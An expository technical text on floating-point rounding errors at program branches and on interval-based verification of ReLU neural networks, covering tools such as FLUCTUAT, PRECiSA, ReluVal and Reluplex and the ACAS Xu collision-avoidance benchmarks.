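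Goubault and Putot also analysed a model of a car's transmission that reads two pressures from lookup tables. At an angle of 34 and a speed of 14, the second pressure is 1,000. If a sensor measures the angle as 35 or the speed as 13, the pressure drops to 0.

| Program | Input error | Bound on output error | Output bound divided by input error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator | 0.00001 | 0.0000355 | 3.6 |
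| Square root | 0.001 | 0.039 | 39 |
| Transmission, second pressure | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last column depends on the input error the researchers chose. Reducing that error to a tenth would leave the interpolator's ratio about the same until rounding dominated, but would multiply the square root's ratio by about ten because the jump stays at 0.0233. The transmission's first pressure is always 1,000, with no error, so a single program can have one output that jumps and another that doesn't.

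*On Sound Compilation of Reals* (2013) reports a similar case from an independent tool. Researchers had already used a small function, cav10, to test bounds on output ranges, which are easy to verify. The new tool also bounded the difference between the exact and machine results. It found an error as large as the result, because the function is discontinuous.

Loops can be unstable too. Another of Goubault and Putot's programs refines a square-root estimate until two successive estimates are close enough. For inputs from 16 to 16.002, FLUCTUAT proves that in exact arithmetic the loop always stops after six rounds, within about 10⁻⁸ of the true root. For single-precision numbers, which have about seven digits, its bound is about 10⁻⁶, mostly because of the unstable stopping test. For some of these inputs, the single-precision loop never stops, and a bound on the final output cannot show this.

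Researchers chose all of these programs to demonstrate a tool and did not draw them at random from a larger body of software. The examples therefore show how large a jump can be in realistic code, but not how common jumps are. A survey would have to sample guards from many programs and count those whose branches give different values where the guard switches.

### Wide bounds without a jump

A bound that stays wide as the input narrows does not prove that the program is discontinuous. Goubault and Putot extended their first example with z = x·x, computed by the same formula in both branches. z is therefore continuous in x, but their basic analysis fails to show it. Affine arithmetic adds an error term of size up to 0.125 to each square. The two branches use separate symbols for their error terms, so the difference between these terms can be as large as 0.25 for any u.

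They fix this with the mean value theorem. Near the guard, the first branch's error symbol lies between 1 + 8ε and 1 + 4ε, so it is close to 1 when ε is close to 0. The same holds for the other branch's symbol. The two error terms then nearly cancel, leaving a difference of at most a constant times u.

Different tools can also give very different bounds for the same program. *Towards a Compiler for Reals* (2014) compares FLUCTUAT with Rosa, a tool that uses an automatic theorem prover to tighten its bounds. One test program computes the square root of 1 + x, using an approximation for small x and the library function otherwise. Rosa bounded the program's error by 2.76 × 10⁻⁹, and FLUCTUAT bounded it by 0.4289. If Rosa's bound is sound, nearly all of FLUCTUAT's bound is overestimation. Rosa's bounds were generally much tighter, though FLUCTUAT was faster.

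### Separate cases in PRECiSA

PRECiSA, an open-source NASA tool, analyzes the cases in which the runs take the same branch separately from those in which they take different branches. In *Rigorous Floating-Point Round-Off Error Analysis in PRECiSA 4.0*, Titolo, Moscato and colleagues explain the 2024 version with a short function from aviation. The function takes the difference s between two aircraft's altitudes and their relative vertical speed v, and returns the time until they reach the same altitude. If s·v < 0, the gap is closing and the function returns −s/v. Otherwise it returns −1 to indicate that there is no such time.

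| Exact run returns | Machine returns | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −s/v | −s/v | rounding in s, v and the division |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −s/v | −1 | at least 1 |
| −1 | −s/v | at least 1 |

On the example's input ranges, PRECiSA bounds the error in the first two cases by about 3.23 × 10⁻¹³. In the other two, the run that divides returns a time of zero or more, and the other returns −1, so they differ by at least 1. The difference has no upper limit if v can be arbitrarily close to zero. (The printed formula for the third case, |−s/v − 1|, seems to have a sign error, because it gives 0 when the two outputs are 1 and −1.)

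The size of this jump depends partly on the value the programmer chose to return for "no such time". If that value were −1,000, the outputs would differ by at least 1,000. A large error bound here means that the machine may report a time when there is none, or miss one that exists.

PRECiSA also finds where instability can happen. It expresses the condition under which the runs take different branches as a formula and splits the input domain into boxes. It then uses interval arithmetic to classify each box as certainly, possibly or certainly not meeting the condition, and keeps splitting the "possibly" boxes until they reach a minimum size. For a function that returns 1 inside an ellipse and −1 outside, the remaining boxes form a thin strip along the ellipse's border.

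Titolo and colleagues report error bounds for eight functions from NASA's DAIDALUS library, which helps uncrewed aircraft avoid other traffic. The bounds from the faster of two methods ranged from 1.77 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 1.07 × 10⁻⁷. These figures do not separate stable from unstable cases, so they give little information about the size of jumps. Titolo and colleagues also mention unstable guards found in NASA's geofencing and collision-avoidance software, so the problem also occurs outside constructed examples.

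Of the six error analysers the paper compares, only PRECiSA and FLUCTUAT support conditionals. Its measurements compare PRECiSA with three of the others on formulas without branches, so they do not show which analyser's bounds are tighter at a jump.

*A Step Function Abstract Domain for Granular Floating Point Error Analysis* (2024) gives the error as a function of the variable's value instead of a single upper bound for all values. For Goubault and Putot's first program, such a function could show an error near −2 just below x = 2 and near u elsewhere. A single bound would be about 2 for every input.

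### Cutting at the guard

Input splitting cuts a box at places that need not match the program's guards, so a guard usually still runs through some piece. Path splitting cuts at the guard itself, and the analyser follows each outcome through the later steps, delaying the join. Rival and Mauborgne developed this method, which they call trace partitioning, for Astrée, an analyser that checks control software for run-time errors. Trace partitioning groups runs by their history, such as the branch taken at a chosen guard or the number of loop iterations. Each group has its own bounds until the analyser merges it with others.

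The two complementary steps s and t show the benefit. Joining after each conditional gave [0, 2] for s + t on any box around zero. Path splitting gives:

- x < 0 at both guards: s = 0 and t = 1, so the sum is 1.
- x ≥ 0 at both guards: s = 1 and t = 0, so the sum is 1.
- Different outcomes at the two guards: no x satisfies both conditions, so the analyser drops these paths.

The join is [1, 1], the exact range. But if the analyser keeps 0 in both pieces, the contradictory paths survive at x = 0, with sums of 0 and 2, and the result is [0, 2] again. An analyser of machine numbers can remove these paths by ending the negative piece at the largest machine number below zero.

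Path splitting also tightens the bound for the loop that halves a number and counts the halvings n. On a narrow box around 2, one path has n = 1 and a remainder just below 1, and the other has n = 2 and a remainder near 1/2. Adding n to the remainder's base-2 logarithm gives nearly 1 on both paths, whereas the bound without splitting is [0, 2].

More generally, suppose each surviving path is taken by some input and has interval Lipschitz constant L. If the analyser joins only the final outputs, the excess width is at most 2L·w(X), by the same argument as for a single conditional. Path splitting does not remove jumps in the program's output.

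### The number of paths

Each guard can double the number of paths, so n guards can produce 2ⁿ paths, or 1,048,576 for 20 guards. Often most of these paths are impossible. For example, if 20 guards compare a single variable with 20 thresholds, at most 21 paths are possible, one for each interval the thresholds create. But if each guard tests a different input and all are undecided, every path is possible. Neuron splitting, which treats the two cases of an undecided ReLU neuron separately, has the same worst case.

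Function calls also multiply paths, because each case inside the function combines with each case of its arguments. PRECiSA can expand all the combinations or replace a call with the function's worst-case error. For one DAIDALUS function, the expansion had not finished after five minutes, while the replacement gave a bound of 1.77 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the replacement can lose the connection between variables that path splitting is meant to preserve.

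A loop tests the guards inside it again in every round, so one undecided guard can produce 2⁵⁰ paths (about 10¹⁵) in 50 rounds. If the number of rounds is unlimited, so is the number of paths. The analyser therefore needs a cut-off, such as following the first few rounds separately and joining the rest. It can then use widening, which replaces growing bounds with ones wide enough to cover all later rounds. Titolo and colleagues have applied PRECiSA's widening to simple programs whose error settles after a few rounds, and say that loops in general need more work.

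Boussu, Kosmatov and Védrine (2024), in *A Case Study on Numerical Analysis of a Path Computation Algorithm*, encountered this problem in an industrial route planner from Thales. The program has more than 6,200 lines and finds a low-cost route across a grid of 200 by 200 points. They first ran it with Cadna, which carries three randomly rounded copies of each value but forces them all to take the same branch. Cadna estimated the relative error in the route's cost at about 10⁻¹⁵ and reported 482,538 unstable branchings. The cost from an ordinary run differed from Cadna's by 0.00125, or about 0.3%, far more than the estimated error.

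Next they used Verrou, which also rounds at random but lets each run take its own branches. Ten runs produced routes with between 300 and 324 points. Their costs had a standard deviation of only 0.000268, so the route varied much more than its cost. This is plausible for a planner, because two different routes can cost nearly the same.

Their third tool, FLDLib, splits paths. The programmer marks a section of code, and the tool saves the memory at its start, runs the section once for each possible path and merges the results at the end. The first unstable test came from dividing 0.5 by 0.005 and dropping the fraction. The machine computes a quotient of 100, but the stored value of 0.005 is slightly too large, so the exact quotient of the stored numbers is just below 100 and truncates to 99. FLDLib ran both cases and got the same route, with a relative error in cost of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, so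 the difference of 1 in the truncated quotient did not carry through to the output.

This analysis took 114 minutes for four paths. Along one path, FLDLib encountered 351,296 unstable branches. Boussu and colleagues estimate that a complete analysis would take 2³⁵¹²⁹⁶ × 114/4 minutes. They then concentrated on the one unstable location in the code that builds the final route. This took 17 hours and 20 minutes for another four paths and gave a cost error of 4.71 × 10⁻¹³. They write that they would have to cover all 351,296 branches to learn whether the true error is closer to that figure or to the 0.00127 estimated with Verrou.

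All these branches come from only five places in the code, which the program executes many times. Boussu and colleagues have therefore started to merge paths immediately after each place, storing a value such as "100 if b, otherwise 99", where b is an unknown truth value. Like Tupper's labels, this records which side of the jump a value came from. The analyser no longer has to rerun the rest of the program for each outcome, but the stored conditions can nest and grow as the program executes more guards.

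## Experiments with input splitting on neural networks

A ReLU network branches at every neuron, but the two branches of max(0, x) agree at zero, so the network's output is continuous. An analyser can therefore split the input box anywhere, without locating the branch conditions, and the bounds still tighten. In 2018, Wang and colleagues used this principle in ReluVal, a network checker. They describe it as the first system to give formal guarantees about neural networks using interval arithmetic. It also appears to be the first to take the convergence theorem for networks from proof to working software.

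### How ReluVal works

ReluVal takes a network, an input box and a property, such as "the output is at most 20". Like the loop that Boetius and colleagues describe, it bounds the output, drops the box if every value within the bounds satisfies the property, and otherwise cuts the box in two. Before each cut, ReluVal runs the network on one or more points in the box (by default, only the midpoint) and reports any violation as a counterexample. This can find a counterexample much earlier than the loop of Boetius and colleagues, which finds one only when every value within the bounds violates the property. If ReluVal has no answer after a preset number of rounds, it stops.

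The two halves of a box do not depend on each other, so separate processor cores can check them at the same time. Some regions need far more cuts than others, so Wang and colleagues had to keep moving work from busy threads to idle ones.

ReluVal chooses which side to cut by estimating how strongly each input affects the output. It works backwards through the network to compute an interval for the output's derivative with respect to each input. A neuron contributes a factor of 1 if its input is positive on the whole box, 0 if its input is negative on the whole box, and [0, 1] if the computed bounds allow both signs. ReluVal then multiplies the largest absolute value in each derivative interval by the width of that input's side and cuts the side with the highest product.

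In the steering network, which computes x + 2y on its input box, the derivatives are 1 and 2. The sides have widths 2 and 4, so the products are 2 and 8, and ReluVal cuts y first. (The printed pseudocode uses the upper end of the derivative interval instead of the largest absolute value. Taken literally, it would rank an input with derivative −10 below one with derivative 1.)

This product measures how much an input changes the output, not how much it adds to the excess width. Under plain interval arithmetic, the steering network's excess is twice the width of the x side plus twice the width of the y side. When the sides are equally wide, x and y therefore add the same excess, although y changes the output twice as much. A poor choice of side makes the proof take longer but cannot make it wrong.

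If the derivative interval for one input is entirely positive or entirely negative over the whole box, the output reaches its highest and lowest values at the ends of that input's interval. ReluVal then replaces the interval with its two endpoints instead of splitting it. In the steering network, both derivatives are positive, so a single run at x = 6 and y = 5 gives the exact maximum, 16.

The shortcut works for a limit on one output, but comparing two outputs requires the derivative of their difference. For example, x and x/2 + max(0, x − 1/2) both rise on [0, 1] and are equal at both ends, so checking only the endpoints would miss that the first is larger by 1/4 at x = 1/2.

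### Why the theorem covers the whole network

The convergence theorem applies because the product of the layers' largest row sums is an interval Lipschitz constant for the whole network. The ReLU contributes a factor of 1 because it leaves [l, u] unchanged if l ≥ 0, maps it to [0, 0] if u ≤ 0, and otherwise narrows it to [0, u].

Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a chain of inequalities, but one of them, max(0, u) − l ≤ u − l, is false for negative intervals. For [−3, −2], it would mean that 3 ≤ 1. The conclusion still holds for these intervals because the ReLU returns [0, 0].

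They also expect splitting to work faster on stable networks, because such networks have small Lipschitz constants. But the theorem uses the interval constant, which can be large even when the ordinary Lipschitz constant is small. In the five random orthogonal layers that Krukowski and colleagues analysed, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the width by a factor of about 4,000.

The formula that Wang and colleagues print for the split enclosure has a more serious error. They cut each of the d inputs into N pieces and join

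F(X₁,ᵢ, X₂,ᵢ, …, X_d,ᵢ) for i = 1, …, N,

where Xₖ,ᵢ is the i-th piece of input k. Every input uses the same i, so the formula covers only the N boxes along the diagonal. For x − y on the unit square, these boxes give [−1/N, 1/N], while the true range is [−1, 1]. Covering the whole box requires every combination of pieces, and there are N^d of these.

The error in the printed formula does not affect ReluVal itself. The program cuts one side at a time and keeps both halves, so its boxes always cover the original box. But the formula understates how much computation splitting takes, because it implies that N times the work makes the bounds N times tighter for any number of inputs.

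### Cutting the steering network's input

Halving both sides of the steering network's box gave four boxes and proved the limit of 20. Wang and colleagues halve only y and leave x in [4, 6]:

| y | 2x + 3y | x + y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 5] | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] |
| [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
| [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |

The intervals for the two halves combine into [2, 20], which proves that the steering angle stays at or below 20, but with no margin. The true range is [6, 16], so the excess width has fallen from 12 to 8.

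Splitting y more finely cannot remove the excess on its own. With y split into M parts, the excess is 4 + 8/M, because x still enters both neurons at its full width. Splitting both x and y into N parts produces N² boxes. Each end of the joined enclosure is then off by 6/N, so the excess is 12/N. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 120 parts per side, or 14,400 boxes.

### Linear expressions instead of numbers

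ReluVal avoids most of this work by carrying a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, both written as linear expressions in the network's inputs. In the first layer, both bounds equal the neuron's weighted sum of the inputs. In later layers, multiplying the previous layer's bounds by a positive weight keeps lower bounds as lower bounds, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps lower and upper.

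At a ReLU, ReluVal keeps both the lower and upper expressions if the lower one is never negative on the box. If the upper expression is never positive on the box, it replaces both with 0. Otherwise, it replaces the lower expression with 0 and keeps the upper one if it is never negative on the box. If the upper expression can be negative, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value on the box.

Both neurons of the steering network are positive on the whole input box. The output expression is therefore (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which has range [6, 16], so ReluVal proves the limit without splitting the box.

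Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove this result in general, showing that the output has no error if no neuron is undecided. The proof goes layer by layer. The expressions in the first layer are exact, and a decided ReLU either keeps its expression or replaces it with 0, so the next weighted sum is exact too.

The argument also shows that, with symbolic bounds, excess width arises only in boxes where some neuron's input crosses the kink of its ReLU at zero. If the analysis leaves any neurons undecided, all expressions before the earliest layer containing one are exact, so the input to an undecided neuron in that layer really does take both signs on the box.

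Splitting with symbolic bounds can settle properties that plain splitting never settles. Plain interval arithmetic cannot prove that max(0, x) − x is never negative on [0, 1], however many pieces it uses, but the symbolic version gets x − x = 0 immediately. On [−1, 2], however, the neuron is undecided, and repeated halving never cuts exactly at 0, so some piece [−a, b] always contains 0 in its interior. On that piece, the lower expression is 0 − x, which falls to −b. The output is never negative, but its minimum is exactly 0, which leaves no margin for a loose bound, so the loop runs until it reaches its limit.

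### The error at an undecided neuron

Replacing an upper expression with a number loosens the bound. If a neuron's input lies in [−2, 2], ReluVal uses 2 as the upper bound on the output everywhere, even where the input is negative and the true output is 0. In general, the error can reach the upper bound u, which can be nearly the whole width of the input interval.

A sloping line does better. The graph of the ReLU on [l, u] runs along zero from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) stays above it, and the two together enclose a triangle. For an input z, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). It is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is

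−u·l/(u − l).

With a = −l, this becomes a·u/(a + u). Since (a − u)² is never negative, 4a·u is at most (a + u)², so the gap is at most (a + u)/4, a quarter of the width of the neuron's input interval. The gap equals a quarter of the width when zero is the midpoint of the interval. On [−2, 2] the gap is 1, and on [−0.1, 3.9], which has the same width, it is less than 0.1.

In *Divide and Slide*, Huang, Fan and colleagues compare the triangle with two alternatives. A rectangle drops the connection between a neuron's input and output. An exact description keeps both cases but needs an extra integer variable, which makes the calculation harder.

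Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, uses the upper line of the triangle and a parallel lower line through zero. Wang and colleagues show that no other pair of straight lines has a smaller maximum error. Unlike constant bounds, these lines depend on the inputs, so later layers can cancel some of the input terms that neurons share.

As the input box narrows, the interval at each neuron narrows too, and the gap shrinks with it. Convergence is therefore still first-order in boxes that cross a kink. The weights of later layers multiply the gap, so a gap in an early layer can grow before it reaches the output.

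### Scores and choices

The main test case for these methods was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Neural networks then replaced the table and needed less than three megabytes (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017, *Reluplex*).

Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one piece of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score.

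The scores are Lipschitz functions of the inputs, but the answer with the lowest score can change abruptly. Suppose a network with one input x gives "left" the score x and "right" the score 1 − x. The choice changes from left to right at x = 1/2, so any box with this point in its interior, however narrow, contains inputs with both answers.

Checkers therefore bound the difference between scores. In this example, the difference is x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1, which passes through zero at x = 1/2 without a jump. On [0.6, 0.7] it lies in [0.2, 0.4], which is positive, so "right" has the lower score on the whole box. Subtracting one output from another only adds a weighted sum at the end of the network, so the difference has an interval Lipschitz constant and the convergence theorem applies.

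The choice jumps at x = 1/2, where the difference is zero. Near that point, the enclosure of the difference becomes narrow but contains zero, so it cannot determine the choice. No method could, because both choices occur there.

Subtracting scores before computing numerical bounds also helps. For x in [0, 1], 10x + 1 is always 1 more than 10x, but their separate ranges, [1, 11] and [0, 10], overlap, so the ranges alone don't show which score is lower.

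Some properties require only that one piece of advice does not have the lowest score. Some other score must then be lower at every point, but which one can vary from point to point. The quantity to bound is therefore that advice's score minus the smallest of the other scores. Taking a minimum does not cause a jump, so the theorem still applies.

### One network at a time

ACAS Xu has a second source of jumps. The full system has seven inputs, and the remaining two are the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Katz and colleagues confirm that the developers reduced each of these to a fixed list of values and trained a separate network for each combination. The previous advice has five possible values and the time has nine, from 0 to 100, which makes 45 networks.

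The program that selects a network is a branching program, and neighbouring networks may give different outputs at the point where it switches between them. An analysis of all seven inputs together would have to join the outputs of different networks. Checking each network separately avoids this and amounts to path splitting with only 45 paths, each containing a ReLU network with no jump.

Checking each network separately doesn't cover what happens over time. The system's advice becomes the "previous advice" at the next step, so a jump in the chosen advice changes which network runs next. Katz and colleagues found that the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advice. They left for future work the task of combining their method with one that could show that following the advice avoids collisions.

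### Times on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues' checker, Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. It keeps a trial value for each neuron's input and output and repairs violated equations and ReLU constraints one at a time. After repairing the same ReLU five times, it splits that neuron into its negative and positive cases. It also tightens interval bounds as it runs, and once it had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

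Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex on the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had defined. Times are in seconds and cover all the networks listed:

| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30 |
| 2. Same intruder: "clear" is not the worst advice | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 1.05 |
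| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 1.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear" | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 31 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 107 |
| 6. Distant intruder: "clear" | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 1,069 |
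| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 7 |
| 10. Distant intruder, another network: "clear" | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 2,165 |

Wang and colleagues added five properties, with speed-ups from 36 to 24,580 times. They report an average speed-up of 200 times but don't explain how they averaged. If each timeout is counted at its limit, the 15 speed-ups have a median of 107 and a geometric mean of about 120. In total running time, ReluVal is only about 8.5 times as fast, largely because property 2 takes up two thirds of its total.

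The ReluVal paper also reports that ReluVal took about four hours to prove a property on which Reluplex had run for more than five days without a conclusion. This is probably property 1, since the times match. When Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex, it proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four.

For property 2, Wang and colleagues left out two networks because Reluplex had reported false counterexamples caused by rounding errors. Katz and colleagues had warned that Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic did not guarantee correct answers. ReluVal rounds its interval bounds outward, so rounding cannot invalidate its proofs.

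Katz and colleagues' robustness tests show that the width of the box strongly affects the proof time. They checked whether the advice at a given point stayed the same when each input changed by up to δ. For one point, it stayed the same at every δ tested, but the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05 and 14,560 at 0.1. This increase would be expected if wider boxes leave more neurons undecided, but they did not report the number of undecided neurons at each width.

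### Finding the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs

ReluVal can also keep splitting a box after finding a counterexample, to separate the safe part from the unsafe part. In one test, only the distance varied, from 400 to 10,000, and the network was supposed to advise a strong right turn. ReluVal split this range into about 262,000 pieces and found that the advice was correct up to 6,402.36 and wrong beyond it, with one piece left unresolved.

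Two more tests each varied a single angle. One had two boundaries between safe and unsafe inputs and left two pieces unresolved. The other had one boundary and left one piece unresolved. The choice of advice changes abruptly at each boundary, so a piece that straddles it contains both safe and unsafe inputs, and further splitting only makes that piece narrower.

### Which part of the method does the work

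Wang and colleagues state that symbolic bounds reduced the error in the output bounds by 85.67% compared with plain interval arithmetic. They give this figure only in their introduction, without specifying which networks or input boxes it came from. If the figure is typical, symbolic bounds make the error about seven times smaller. Since convergence is first-order, plain splitting would have to divide each side of the input box into about seven parts to achieve the same reduction, which would produce 16,807 boxes for a network with five inputs.

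Their evaluation reports how much each technique improved on plain interval arithmetic with splitting:

| Technique | Reduction in average number of successive cuts | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic bounds | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choosing the most influential input | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity shortcut | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Each further round of cuts doubles the number of boxes, so halving the number of rounds saves far more than half the time. If every box needed 27 rounds, there would be 134 million boxes. With 49% fewer rounds, there would be roughly 13,000 boxes, a reduction of 99.99%.

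The reduction in width was smaller on image networks. In the Neurify experiments, Wang and colleagues measured average output widths on three networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their improved symbolic bounds reduced the average width from 112 to 52 on the smallest network and from 1,271 to 624 on the largest. These are widths of enclosures, so we cannot tell how much excess remained without knowing the true ranges.

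The comparison with Reluplex cannot isolate the effect of input splitting, because ReluVal also differs from Reluplex in its bounds, its arithmetic and its use of many processor cores. (Wang and colleagues mention 8 cores in their abstract and 16 in their description of the set-up.) They also give separate figures for each of ReluVal's techniques, but only for the number of successive cuts and the running time.

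The experiments also did not measure the excess width at successive values of N, which would have tested the theorem's rate directly, or run ReluVal on a network with jumps for comparison. The evidence that bounds shrink in proportion to the box therefore comes from the theorem's proof. The experiments show that, for these networks, the constants were small enough for verification to finish in hours.

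The ACAS Xu properties also suit input splitting because there are only five inputs, and some properties barely let one of them vary. In properties 5 and 6, the other aircraft's heading stays within 0.005 radians. But a smaller input box can still take longer to check. ReluVal took 15,640 seconds on property 9, compared with 9,240 on property 7, even though property 7 covers almost the whole input domain and property 9 a much smaller part.

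### Handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues also tried ReluVal on a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and two hidden layers of 512 neurons, and it classifies 98.28% of the test images correctly. They tried to prove that its answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a given amount, presumably on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Of 1,000 random test images, ReluVal proved this for 956 with changes of up to 1, and for 721 with changes of up to 2.

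The ReluVal paper's introduction also reports that 39.4% of 5,000 images were proved safe for changes of up to 5. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's evaluation, where the share of images proved safe falls quickly towards zero as the allowed change rises to 5. It also conflicts with the Neurify experiments, in which ReluVal always timed out on MNIST networks for changes of 5 or more.

Cutting each of the 784 sides once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 237 digits. A proof for an image can therefore cut only a tiny fraction of the sides, so its success depends mainly on how tight the symbolic bounds are on the original box.

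## What splitting costs as inputs grow: later experiments

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so ReluVal could check them by splitting their input boxes. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so later verifiers either avoid most of the boxes or split neurons instead.

### The number of boxes

Suppose a network's output must not exceed a limit, and its highest true value is m below that limit, so the margin is m. Let w be the width of the input box and L the network's interval Lipschitz constant. If we cut every side into N equal parts, the upper end of the joined enclosure is at most L·w/N too high, as the proof of the convergence theorem showed. It therefore stays within the limit once L·w/N is at most m. This takes

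N = L·w/m

parts per side (rounded up), or N^d boxes for d inputs.

If L·w/m is 10, five inputs require 100,000 boxes, twelve require 10¹², and the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image require 10⁷⁸⁴. At a million boxes per second, five inputs take a tenth of a second, twelve take 12 days, and no computer could finish the image. Halving the margin doubles L·w/m, which multiplies the number of boxes by 32 for five inputs and by 4,096 for twelve.

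N^d is an upper bound, but some formulas do need a number of boxes that grows this way. Let f be the sum of xᵢ − xᵢ over d inputs, each in [0, 1]. It is always 0, and we want to prove that it is at most m. On a box with sides s₁, …, s_d, interval arithmetic gives the upper bound s₁ + … + s_d, so the sides of every box must add up to at most m. The largest box allowed is a cube with sides m/d and volume (m/d)^d. Covering the unit cube therefore takes at least (d/m)^d boxes, wherever the program makes its cuts. With five inputs and m = 1/2, that is 100,000 boxes.

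### Where the boxes pile up

Most functions are not flat, and a splitting program cuts only the boxes it has not yet settled. For example, proving that x(1 − x) is at most 0.26 on [0, 1] took 50 equal pieces, but repeatedly halving only the unsettled pieces takes 18. Two of these are 1/4 wide, and the eight between 0.4375 and 0.5625, around the maximum at 1/2, are 1/64 wide.

Most of the pieces are where the output is close to the limit, because a box passes once its width is at most 1/L times the margin at some point inside it. Where the output is far below the limit, large boxes pass. Lowering the limit to 0.2501 raises the number of equal pieces from 50 to 5,000, but raises the number of adaptive pieces only about tenfold.

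In a ReLU network, the output is made of flat facets, so the margin often grows in proportion to the distance from the worst point. Consider a cube centred on that point and a second cube inside it, half as wide. If boxes a quarter as wide as the outer cube are small enough for the shell between the two cubes, the shell takes 4^d − 2^d boxes, where d is the number of inputs. That is 12 boxes for two inputs and 992 for five. The next shell inwards is half as wide and takes the same number of boxes, each half as wide. Halving the smallest margin therefore adds about 992 boxes for five inputs, instead of multiplying the total by 32. The number of boxes per shell still grows exponentially with d.

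If the margin is small along a whole line or surface, boxes cluster along all of it. The sum of xᵢ − xᵢ is the extreme case, because its margin is the same everywhere, so adaptive splitting saves no boxes.

### When the margin is zero

If m is zero, the formula gives no finite number of boxes. Hjort and Rezine (2026) illustrate the problem in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* with a network that computes x + max(0, y − x), which equals max(x, y). Both inputs lie in [0, 1], so the output never exceeds 1. Plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, and symbolic bounds with sloping lines give 3/2.

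Repeated cuts parallel to the axes never prove the limit of 1, because some box always touches the corner x = y = 1. If that box has sides s and t, its symbolic upper bound is 1 + s·t/(s + t), which is always above 1. Halving both sides only halves the excess. If the limit is 1.01, six halvings of each side are enough for this corner box.

Zero margins arise naturally in control engineering. To prove that a controller brings a system to rest, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step by at least a fixed share of its value, the system settles. At the rest point, V stays at zero, so the requirement has no margin there.

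Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, handle this with a small tolerance, which makes the margin positive but weakens the result. Their sample code sets the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ and requires V to fall by a tenth at each step, to within that tolerance, so the proof guarantees a fall only while V is above 10⁻⁵. For systems in continuous time, they leave out a small region around the rest point.

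### Splitting neurons instead

Neuron splitting applies path splitting to a network, by treating the negative and positive cases of an undecided ReLU neuron separately.

For max(x, y), one neuron is undecided. If its input, y − x, is negative, the output is x. Otherwise, the output is x + (y − x) = y. Neither x nor y can exceed 1, so checking these two cases proves that the output is at most 1, while input splitting never completes the proof.

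Once every neuron has a fixed case, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The inputs that produce this combination of cases form a box with one slice cut off for each neuron split. A linear program, which optimises a weighted sum under linear conditions, finds the exact highest output in that region. A network has finitely many neurons, so the search ends even if the margin is zero, as long as the solver is exact.

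The worst case is still exponential, at 2^U cases for U undecided neurons (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so it could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Deciding one more neuron in advance halves the worst case.

Many combinations of cases are impossible, especially when there are few inputs. Each neuron in the first layer switches along a flat surface in the input space, and 50 such surfaces divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable combinations. On a small box, most neurons may be decided before any splitting. The amount of computation neuron splitting takes therefore depends on how many neurons the box leaves undecided, and that number can be small even for an image with thousands of inputs.

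The finite limit applies to ReLU and other functions made of straight pieces. A smooth function such as the sigmoid can be split indefinitely, because each piece is still curved.

### Using the condition that a split creates

Splitting a neuron helps only if the program uses the resulting condition on the inputs. In the earlier example, max(0, x) − x has a minimum of 0 on [−1, 2]. When x ≤ 0, the output is −x. If the program minimizes −x over all of [−1, 2] instead of [−1, 0], it gets a lower bound of −2.

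With one input, the program could shorten the interval to [−1, 0]. With several inputs, the condition usually cuts the box at an angle, so the remaining region is no longer a box. Verifiers handle this by adding a multiple of the condition to the output expression. Here the condition is x ≤ 0, so adding β·x for any β ≥ 0 never raises the expression where the condition holds. The minimum of −x + βx over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the expression is 0 everywhere, which proves the property.

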